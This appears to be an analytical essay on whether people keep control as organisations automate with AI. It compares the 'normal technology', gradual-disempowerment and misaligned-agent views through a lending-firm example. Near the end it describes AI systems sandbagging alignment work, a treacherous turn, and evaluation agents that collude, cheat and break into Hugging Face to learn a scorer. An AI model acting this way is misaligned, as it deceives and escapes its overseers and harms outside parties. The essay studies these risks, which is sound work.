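# AI as a Tool Run by People, and the Gradual Automation of Firms and States

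## What it means for people to run an organisation that uses AI

Firms, public offices and armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort information and recommend decisions, and increasingly to make them. An AI agent, a system that uses software and other tools to carry out a task over many steps by itself, can take over a whole piece of work that an employee used to do. Researchers disagree about what happens to human control as organisations automate. Some expect people to stay in charge of AI as they did of earlier machines. Some fear that an AI system will turn against its owners, and others fear that people will gradually lose influence even if no system ever does. *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (CBS News, October 2026) reports researchers' warnings that the time to prepare for this gradual loss is now.

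An imaginary firm lends to households and receives 1,000 applications a day. At first it uses AI for advice. An AI system suggests an answer for each application, and forty loan officers each handle 25 applications a day, spending about nineteen minutes on each. Later the firm moves to approval. The AI system decides, and five officers each confirm 200 decisions a day, spending a little over two minutes on each. The firm then moves to audit. The AI system decides and pays out without prior confirmation, and two staff members review a random sample of 20 files a day. Finally, the firm also automates rule-writing. An AI agent studies the repayments and drafts the lending rules (who may borrow, how much, and at what rate), which the board of directors signs once a quarter.

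People at the firm could disagree about the step at which people stopped deciding. The firm's lawyers might say it was the audit step, since until then a person signed off every loan. A loan officer would more likely say it was the approval step.

In December 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled on a version of this question. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay and passes the score to lenders. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA argued that only the lender made a decision. The court disagreed. According to the National Law Review, it held that calculating the score already counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers'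 chambers Cloisters, quotes the court's observation that a low score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal. By that reasoning, if a lender's officers nearly always follow the AI's advice, they may have stopped deciding even at the stage where the AI only advises.

### Authority on paper and in practice

Economists already had terms for the difference between signing off on a decision and making it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision, which may lie with whoever has the information.

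In their model a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that all look alike until somebody investigates. The boss learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss knows the facts, she picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows them, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because choosing blind could turn out worse. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of her own investigating, she can expect

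EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Everything after the plus sign comes from cases where the boss rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal. The boss can overrule the subordinate at any time, but the subordinate still has effective authority in a share (1 − E)e of cases.

If an AI system takes the subordinate's place and always has an answer, e is close to 1. If the officers at the approval step work out only one file in ten for themselves, the AI system has effective authority over the other nine, even though the officers' names are on all ten.

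Rubber-stamping is sensible in this model. It is best for the boss to check less as the subordinate becomes better informed and as α rises, so officers have good reason to check less when an AI system is accurate and well behaved. The firm may not lose much either, since with α at 0.98 it gives up 2 per cent of the value on the files nobody reads. But Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed, whereas a lender cannot assume it will stay the same, and an officer who no longer reads files will find it hard to notice that α has dropped. The model's main reason for giving up formal authority also applies poorly to AI. A human subordinate works harder at finding good projects when nobody can overrule him, but software does not need that encouragement, and the lending firm automates to save money and time.

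Delegation here means giving a decision to someone or something else while keeping the right to take it back. (Aghion and Tirole call this "contingent delegation" and use "delegation" alone for a transfer that the boss cannot reverse.) In their example, the boss loses an amount c if she reverses a project that has begun, so she reverses it only when more than c is at stake. If most mistakes would lose her less than c, she lets most of them stand. For the lending firm at the approval step, c is a few minutes of an officer's time. After some years in which people only audit, taking back the job of deciding loans would mean hiring and training dozens of people to do work that hardly anyone at the firm remembers how to do.

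### Seeing, stopping and changing the rule

Whether people still control a decision therefore depends on what they can do about it and how much effort or loss that would involve. We can test this by asking whether people can see the decision, stop it, and change the rule behind it, and how much effort or loss each would involve.

| Step | See the decision | Stop it | Change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
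| Advice | The officer reads the whole file, as the job requires | The officer ignores the suggestion, at almost no cost | Managers rewrite the policy and retrain forty officers |
| Approval | The officer sees an answer and a short reason; a proper reading takes eight times the minutes available | The officer withholds approval and falls behind | Managers rewrite the policy and engineers adjust the system |
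| Audit | Staff see one file in 50, after the event | Staff can reverse a single loan late, or switch off the system and halt all lending | Managers still write the policy, but learn how it works mostly from samples and totals |
| Rule-writing | The board sees a summary from the agent that drafted the rules | The board refuses to sign and keeps last quarter's rules | The board needs somebody able to draft a rival set, and may employ nobody who can |

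Checking a random sample of decisions can be a slow way to find a systematic error. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 applicants a day and wrongly refuses one in 200, always people with some unusual kind of income. That is five people a day. An auditor who checks one file in 50 will see one of these refusals every ten days on average. By then the firm has turned away about fifty people, and the one case the auditor sees looks like an oddity. Doubling the sample would halve the wait. Checking more files with unusual incomes would find the cases much faster, but somebody would already have to suspect the pattern.

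Automation also makes some kinds of control easier. Forty loan officers each apply the same policy slightly differently, and a manager who wants to know how they treat people with unusual incomes has to ask each of them. If the firm keeps a proper log of what its software does, she can look up the answer in an afternoon, and an engineer can change the rule for every applicant overnight. A firm at the audit step with good records and a curious manager could have more control over its lending than it had with forty officers.

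So people stopped deciding in stages. They lost effective authority over individual loans when the officers stopped forming their own views, at the approval stage or perhaps earlier, and gave up formal authority over those loans at the audit stage. Through both changes, they still decided the rules. The rule-writing stage is a bigger change because the board is then in the same position as the officers at the approval stage. It can still refuse, but it has little independent knowledge on which to base a refusal, and only shareholders, regulators and the law are above it.

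### What people lose when they lose control

Much of the literature on "loss of control" is about something more dramatic. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), uses the term for situations where nobody controls the AI systems any more and there is "no clear path to regaining control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that writers on the subject seldom define control, and defines it as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". Anyone who has control in this sense must be able to set and reset goals, which includes changing the rule. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which includes seeing and stopping a decision. Finally, they need enough capacity to cope with whatever happens around them, and subordinate parts whose goals fit those of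 the whole.

People can lose their own ability to choose goals and reach them even if no AI system gains control of anything. Chin and colleagues give the example of judges who lose some control over their work because their courts face a flood of fake evidence made with AI.

They also insist on asking who is in control, and at what level. By their definition, a lending board whose profits rise every quarter is in control of its goal, even if its officers decide nothing and a refused applicant has nobody to argue with.

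They count letting AI choose goals among the most consequential ways for an organisation to lose control. Such systems tend to pursue what is easy to measure, such as revenue growth, so the organisation's stated goals can drift away from its real ones without any single decision being clearly wrong. This mechanism is plausible, but they offer little evidence for it. Their main example is a company that charges $900 an hour for engineers to help clients run AI analysts and plan their use of AI. This shows that the service is being sold, but it is little evidence that any board has lost sight of its organisation's real goals.

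They have a better case for the approval step. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that the company's investigation traced to a generative AI tool. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval, and some of them signed without opening the attachments. But somebody reportedly added the slogan later and never submitted it for approval, so careful reading would not have caught it. People also signed documents without reading them long before AI was available.

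This definition of losing control is very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that it includes people missing a train and governments losing an election. It therefore can't help a board decide when to worry. For that, the board needs to know whether people can recover what they lost, which Chin and colleagues consider the more important question. The cost of reversal in Aghion and Tirole's model is relevant again here.

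### Whose wishes count

Borrowers and staff also have some influence over a lender. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes explicit influence, which people use on purpose by, for example, voting, regulating, striking or choosing what to buy, from implicit influence, which they have because institutions need their work, taxes, spending and obedience. The forty officers at the advice step had both. They could strike, and even if they never did, the firm could not carry out a policy that most of them refused to apply. Two auditors do not limit the firm in this way. The borrowers keep some implicit influence as long as the firm needs households that have the money to repay.

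The word misalignment also has two uses. An AI system is misaligned when it acts against what its developer or user intends. Air Canada's chatbot, another of Chin and colleagues' cases, promised a passenger a discount that contradicted company policy. An institution is misaligned when it fails to serve what people want. The lending firm could have either problem without the other. If the board asks for sound loans and the agent drafts rules that only improve the figures the board uses to judge it, the agent is misaligned. If the board asks for the highest possible return and the agent offers loans that pay best when borrowers misread the terms, the agent has done what the board asked, and the firm is misaligned.

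### Three views, and why speed does not separate them

In the tool view, AI is a technology that people and organisations control, so its risks come from how they use and deploy it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), call it a tool "that we can and should remain in control of", and a supporter of this view would hold the lending firm's board responsible at every step. In the single-agent view, the main risk is that an AI system, or a group of copies acting as one, pursues its own goals and takes power. A supporter of this view would ask what goals the rule-writing agent is pursuing, and whether the board could find out in time. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them, without any coordinated seizure of power. People who fear this, such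 as Kulveit and colleagues, would focus on what happens when most firms and offices, not just this lender, have gone through the same four steps.

The tool view and the argument for gradual disempowerment are both compatible with slow automation, so showing that automation will be slow would not refute either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades, because adoption lags behind invention. Kulveit and colleagues' argument for gradual disempowerment requires only small improvements in what AI can do, not a sudden jump. Speed does distinguish some other views. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, contrasts gradual disempowerment with older accounts of catastrophe in which AI systems rapidly seize control.

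*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets out the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. Loss of control is active when AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, which is the fear behind the single-agent view. It is passive when people hand important decisions to AI because competitors are doing so or because they trust the results. All four of the lending firm's steps are passive in this sense. The tool view and gradual disempowerment differ on whether people who hand over decisions in this way can still take them back.

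They also disagree about the effects of gradual change. Narayanan and Kapoor think it lets people and institutions adapt. Kulveit and colleagues think competition pushes firms to automate throughout, and that firms which hold out eventually lose their place to those that automate. If the lender takes fifteen years over its four steps, its regulators have that long to learn how to inspect it, but by the end most of the officers who could have taken the work back have retired.

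## The case that AI is a tool people control

"AI as Normal Technology," an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, is the best-known statement of the tool view. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue against treating AI as something like a separate species that will decide its own future.

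Narayanan and Kapoor make three claims when they say that AI is normal technology. The first is a description: present-day AI is a tool. The second is a prediction that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, with people and organisations mostly in control throughout. The third is a prescription that people should treat AI as a tool and keep control of it, which Narayanan and Kapoor think requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. All three rest on the causal claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call this the core of their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Many steps lie between a more capable model and any effect on society, so individuals, firms and governments have many opportunities to influence the outcome.

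A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. The description might be true today and false in ten years. The prescription might be good advice even if the prediction is wrong, since people who expect to lose control of something have more reason to try to keep it. The causal claim is the hardest to deny, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it "very weak", but it does not establish the prediction that people will stay in control. They need a further argument for that. A lender's board, for example, could have six chances to intervene and take none of them, because nobody has the time or nobody notices anything wrong.

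### Why capable AI need not be powerful

Narayanan and Kapoor start from how technologies spread. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people take up the products, and eventually firms, habits and laws adapt. They expect limits on how fast AI can move through each stage. Electric motors, for example, had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

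Where mistakes are dangerous, testing slows things down further. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly predicting what a doctor already knew. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons this kind of learning takes time. Developers have to wait for real failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

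The slow spread of AI gives people time, but they could still use that time to hand over decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Human bodies and brains have changed little since prehistory, but knowledge and tools have greatly increased human power. So they compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two. They make an exception for tasks that depend on speed. A chess player working with a chess program, for example, can hardly do better than defer to it. Controlling a nuclear reactor also takes superhuman speed, but engineers automate only the parts that need it and leave people in charge of the whole.

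According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who fear superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) expect rising capability to give AI systems power, and that power to lead to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they disagree with these people about where to intervene. Researchers who doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from becoming powerful concentrate on alignment, which means getting the system not to act against human interests, while Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep it from becoming powerful.

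They think this is feasible because much of what limits an AI system lies outside it. A system cannot get a regulator's approval, the results of a drug trial, or the unwritten knowledge of a firm's older staff by rewriting its own code. They also argue that a system must perform reliably on less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone considers it for more important work.

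A system could also behave well during these trials and badly once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They treat it as an important engineering problem, and point out that developers can use AI to detect deception and examine a model's internals. They class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. They don't think observation could settle the probability of nuclear war in the same way.

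The promotion argument works well against an obviously reckless system, but it helps the lending firm much less. An AI system that lends well for five years will pass every trial, and the firm will promote it for that reason, one step at a time, until the system is drafting the rules. Much the same policy follows from Aghion and Tirole's model. So a capable system can gain a good deal of power through the process that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on to withhold it, without anyone making an obvious mistake.

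### Control without approving every decision

Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical of making a person review and approve every action. They write that in most settings this gives up so much of the benefit of automation that either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe rival wins. This is a large concession, because if they are right, the lending firm can't rely on the approval step alone for safety, and the pressure from less careful rivals is the same pressure that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

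They hope to rely on methods that lie between approving everything and approving nothing. Many come from older branches of engineering, and the lending firm could adopt them. Auditors would test the AI system before the firm switched it on and at intervals afterwards. A monitoring program would alert an officer if, say, refusals in one district doubled in a week. A circuit breaker would halt lending automatically when losses passed a set threshold, and a fail-safe would switch to a simple fixed rule if the system malfunctioned. Under the principle of least privilege, which comes from computer security, the system could reach only the data and accounts it needs for lending. The firm could let staff reverse payouts for a few days. A simpler, more reliable AI system could check the work of the more capable one and pass uncertain cases to a person.

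Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise laws that distinguish only between fully automated decisions and all others. Under such a law, a firm with excellent monitoring may face the same legal burden as a firm with none. The GDPR rule in the SCHUFA case looks like such a law, although the court considered how much lenders relied on the score.

Most of these methods help people see or stop a decision, but do less to help them change the rule behind it. For that, Narayanan and Kapoor look to the work of specifying what an AI system should do, which they expect to take up more of people's jobs, along with supervision. They note that anybody who has hired outsiders to write software knows how much effort it takes to say exactly what one wants. They compare the shift to the Industrial Revolution. Most work was once manual, but factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines,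 programming robots and checking quality. They also cite Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles, look after the freight and deal with customers and paperwork, all of which is harder to automate than highway driving.

This is a plausible forecast of what people will do at work, but it leaves largely open how many of them will have any say. At the lending firm, two auditors replaced forty officers. The auditors' jobs consist entirely of controlling AI, so the firm fits the forecast. Once an AI agent drafts the lending rules, the firm has also automated much of the specifying.

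Firms will be tempted to let AI run larger tasks from end to end, since every handover to a person costs money. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to hold firms back: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." That depends on whom the errors harm. If the lender's AI system makes bad loans, the lender loses money and soon finds out. If the system wrongly refuses five people a day, the lender loses only a little interest, while those people go without a loan. Narayanan and Kapoor know that firms can push such harms onto others and want regulators to step in where that happens. They concede that regulation has gone badly with social media, where it is very hard to trace a harm to a product.

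### What the essay concedes and leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. That may be sensible for a single essay, but it leaves out the organisations where a slow human decision can do the most harm.

Their forecast also stops at a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and they say they do not know what comes after it. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial society would be like, but would have wasted their time trying to predict electricity or computers. This is reasonable advice for forecasters, but gradual disempowerment is a fear about what builds up over a long time, so a forecast that stops early is little help in judging it. They call their forecast the median outcome and attach no probabilities, which leaves room for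 a sizeable chance of something much worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously many harms that fall short of catastrophe, including job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, concentration of power, a weaker free press, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance. They think these harms come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, and that AI amplifies them. Several of these harms reduce ordinary people's influence, so Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Kulveit and colleagues than the word "normal" suggests. The two groups disagree about where that influence goes and how bad the outcome could be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to pass to other people, and they think the results could be extremely serious but are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

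They therefore advise making societies more resilient, meaning better able to absorb and recover from harm, through measures such as protecting the press and whistleblowers and requiring AI developers to be transparent. They also oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, because that would concentrate power and make everyone depend on the same few systems. They admit that one of their proposals, promoting competition by releasing models openly, might make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever appeared.

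### How the authors revised it

By September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought readers needed to separate two of their arguments. The economic argument is that better models will not by themselves remove the obstacles to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first aligning it, which they wrote in the guide "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They said a reader could consistently accept either argument without the other.

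A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had to qualify the safety argument in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. They conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and evaluating a model. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks, because they had underplayed "jaggedness", the unevenness of AI's abilities from one task to another.

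Kapoor and Narayanan now describe the control of AI agents as an unsolved problem. They argue that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but that people will keep control of more capable agents only if companies invest enough in new methods. They still expect extra investment in control to do more good than extra investment in alignment. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and standards for how these companies govern themselves, because known methods help only if companies use them.

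These concessions weaken both the causal claim and the business argument. If agents can do damage during a company's own tests, then some risks arise before deployment, when a customer or a lender's board has had no chance to intervene. OpenAI also lacked precautions even though few companies know more about controlling AI and it had an obvious commercial reason to avoid a public break-in.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that their "continuity hypothesis" has held up. Their evidence is that the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public still reacted fiercely. This is decent evidence that some warnings come early, but it can't show that all of them do, because an incident that agents hid successfully would not be among the known cases.

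Their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, has also changed. In the 2025 guide they wrote that their causal claim would still hold if it happened, although they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. They also thought the field was nowhere close to it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026 that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but doesn't worry much about it, on the grounds that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. That may be right about jobs, but it doesn't settle whether people could still control the systems that such a process produced.

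In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organisation whose topics will include the prospects of recursive self-improvement. They still expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast society is transformed. But they also write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", and that existing institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. The original essay said that keeping control would not take drastic policy interventions. The two statements are compatible, since adapting to AI is a bigger job than controlling it, but the later one would require governments to do much more.

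### Why a bureaucracy would still need people

In May 2026 the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi made a separate argument against the idea that AI will take over the running of institutions. They regard AI as a social technology, a way of reorganising relations among people, like markets, bureaucracies and democracy. All of these reduce a world too complicated for anyone to grasp to summaries that people can act on. A price summarises much about how a product came to be made, a census category summarises a household, and a large language model does something similar with an enormous body of text. Farrell and Shalizi call such summaries coarse-grainings, and each one loses some information.

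Simplifying information discards details, and that loss can make some people richer and others poorer. In nineteenth-century Chicago, buyers sorted grain into a few crude grades, which made it possible to trade grain nationally without inspecting every load. The owners of grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt that the owners were robbing them but struggled to explain how, because the rules looked merely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have the same trouble describing what AI does to them.

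Farrell and Shalizi argue against writers who imagine replacing officials with obedient software, so that orders from the top reach the bottom undistorted. Dean Ball, later the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that managers would be able to say "jump" and have millions of agents ask how high. Farrell and Shalizi reply that carrying out orders is only part of a bureaucracy's work. Officials also have to choose between goals that have no common measure. In the last century, the US Work Projects Administration had to weigh immediate help for the unemployed against stimulating the economy, and the War Production Board had to weigh the war effort against civilian needs. An optimiser can find the best plan only after somebody has decided how much of one goal to give up for the other. That decision is political, and officials face it at every level as they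 work out what an order means in practice. Much coordination also happens sideways and upwards, as offices adjust to each other without instruction from the centre.

Another reason is that, according to Farrell and Shalizi, statistical models achieve good average performance by doing worse on rare cases. An official who meets an unusual case may rethink what the policy is for, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it has learned, possibly with great confidence. A language model that summarises thousands of public comments may likewise find the common themes but miss the one comment with a new idea.

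Officials will also adapt to any measure of their performance. When China's central government judged provincial officials by economic growth, they manipulated the growth figures. If their superiors turn to reports written by AI, Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to shape the documents the AI draws on.

They do see valuable uses for language models in government, such as translating between the jargons of different armed services and piecing together information scattered across offices. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts expect.

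The argument about conflicting goals is the best of these because it doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. If there is no correct rate of exchange between tanks and civilian goods, a better model will not find one. The argument about rare cases is weaker because it rests partly on the limits of particular kinds of model, and because it compares them with a thoughtful official when many officials just apply the rule.

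But even the best argument shows only that AI cannot settle such questions correctly, and governments may let AI settle them anyway. Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that an agency can ask a language model to balance the agency's goals, even though nobody has a general way to measure how well the model does it. They also describe how DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project in the US government, gave language models and agents various open-ended tasks, often with very bad results. So people could lose influence over a bureaucracy even if it works worse without them.

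Comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies is also less reassuring than comparing it to tools, because nobody controls a market the way a person controls a tool. Farrell and Shalizi note that markets and bureaucracies have often looked monstrous to the people they harmed, and that both have displaced older and more intimate ways of organising life.

### Objections and replies

Some critics object mainly to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan expects AI to automate a broad range of tasks and ever larger portions of occupations, and argues that this would be highly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. In the guide they say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, though it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as exceptional. They reply to the argument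 about automation that industrialisation has already redefined work almost completely once. But steam engines and assembly lines mostly took over physical tasks, and many of a manager's tasks are decisions. The history of factory work is therefore a poor guide to what happens if AI takes over most of the tasks in a manager's job.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly the labour market will change. The objection is that they slide from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. That criticism has force, since something without precedent could also arrive slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is about the burden of proof. They assume that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for the usual patterns to apply unless there is specific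 evidence to the contrary. oliviahelens thinks their policy conclusions may be correct anyway, though for reasons that have more to do with AI not being normal.

The journalist Derek Thompson sets out the case that self-improvement would provide such evidence. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario built on rapid AI progress, also treats self-improvement as the main point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that a better technical design does not remove the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems, because those obstacles lie outside the design. This is a good answer where progress has to wait for a clinical trial or a change in the law, but a weaker one for work done entirely in software, where a system can test its own results quickly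 and a company can put it to use without outside permission.

Alexander also disputed their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. He argued that there is no reason to think evolution made humans the best possible forecasters. They replied that he had missed their point, because they were comparing AI with teams of trained people using computers. They think such teams already make almost the best possible use of the available information. Their clarification is fair, but only forecasting contests can settle whether AI can meaningfully outperform these teams.

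Evidence against the framework as a whole is harder to identify. Narayanan and Kapoor told readers that a disappointing new model should not make them more sympathetic to the framework, and that a new breakthrough should not make them more sceptical. That is consistent, since their argument concerns what happens after a capability exists, but it also means that most news about AI cannot count against the framework. They do name one thing to watch, how quickly people adopt AI for tasks with serious consequences. In April 2025 they wrote that they had seen no examples of rapid adoption for such tasks, even where no regulation prevented it.

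## The case that the danger is a misaligned agent

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to learn from an AI system's behaviour in minor jobs before they trust it with major ones. Supporters of the single-agent view doubt that this works on a system capable enough to detect that it is being tested. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out their basic argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and *Superintelligence* (2014). Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, split it into premises and gave each a probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the bleakest version, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

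### From goals to power

Companies want AI agents that can finish a long job unaided, and such an agent has to plan, notice when the plan is failing and try something else. The argument only requires agents to pursue goals in this sense. They don't have to be conscious or want things the way a person does.

Developers can't write an AI's goal in directly. They repeatedly adjust a neural network until its outputs score well, and they can only partly inspect why those outputs do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced people who like sweetness enough to invent sweeteners with almost no energy. Likewise, a system that passes every honesty test may have learned either to be honest or to do what graders reward. The two will be harder to tell apart in more capable systems. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control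 AIs*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, quotes a 2023 OpenAI statement that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us".

Bostrom argued that a system's exact goal matters less than one might think, because nearly any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged, and has more money, computers and knowledge. He called this instrumental convergence. He also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a system will not come to share human aims just by becoming more intelligent.

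A system that understands people would switch it off if it reached for power has a reason to behave well until they can no longer switch it off. Bostrom calls the moment it stops behaving well the treacherous turn. The lending firm's random audits would catch a system that cheated on some files, since it could not know which ones the auditors would pick, but they would miss a system that handled every file properly until it could prevent people from correcting it.

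Carlsmith's premises cover the period to 2070. He gave 65 per cent to such systems becoming feasible and 80 per cent to people having strong incentives to build them. He put 40 per cent on aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use, and 65 per cent on some of the misaligned ones seeking power in very damaging ways. He gave 40 per cent to this ending with nearly everyone disempowered, and 95 per cent to that being an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold, so he multiplied them:

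0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. They are far more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment and whether people could still correct a system that turned out badly.

I think most critics would say the weakest step is the one from "power would be useful" to "the system will seek it". An agent that has to book a flight by five o'clock has little to gain from a second data centre. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) takes up this problem. For a system to behave well in training as a way of gaining power later, it has to understand its own situation, care about what happens after the period on which it is graded, and expect good behaviour now to help it gain that power. Carlsmith put the chance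 of ordinary training methods producing such a system at roughly 25 per cent. The step about hiding is also hard to test. A system that is waiting produces the same record as one that is simply well behaved, so researchers can learn most from systems that hide things badly.

### What gradual automation adds

On this view, the lending firm's four steps matter because of the access they give the AI system. A system that only advises can do little harm by itself. At the audit step it moves money, and at the rule-writing step it shapes what the firm does next quarter. If thousands of firms and offices take the same steps, a misaligned agent may not need to seize much control, because people will have already handed it over.

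A takeover could also come first. If an AI company builds a sufficiently capable system while most lenders still use AI only for advice, the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe won't have time to happen. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on banks and ministries automating, so someone who believes it should worry far more about what happens inside a few AI companies than about whether banks replace their loan officers.

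*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, describes a misaligned AI emerging as an AI company automates its own work. The imaginary company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to write code, then to run experiments, then to do nearly all of its research. Hundreds of thousands of copies work faster than the staff can follow. The staff still hold formal authority, but they learn what is happening mainly from the systems they supervise. One generation of the AI, trained above all to succeed at research, turns out to be misaligned. It deliberately does poor work on alignment and, when OpenBrain asks it to design its successor, plans to make that successor loyal to it.

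Researchers at OpenBrain find evidence of this, and a committee has to decide whether to stop using the system while a Chinese rival is close behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using it. The system's successor wins the trust of officials, who give it a growing role in the economy and the armed forces, and it eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee restricts the system and builds a more transparent one, and a very small group of people ends up with enormous power.

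This is a persuasive story about the lending firm's four steps. People lose effective authority through ordinary delegation, and an AI system later exploits that loss. But the story is fiction, so it shows only that this route is coherent. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject "fast takeoff" scenarios altogether, and they would expect the story to fail at the step from faster research to power over the outside world.

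### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. It intended each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do.

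About a third of ExploitGym's tasks cannot be solved in the required way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for the method. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how that scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help other agents. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

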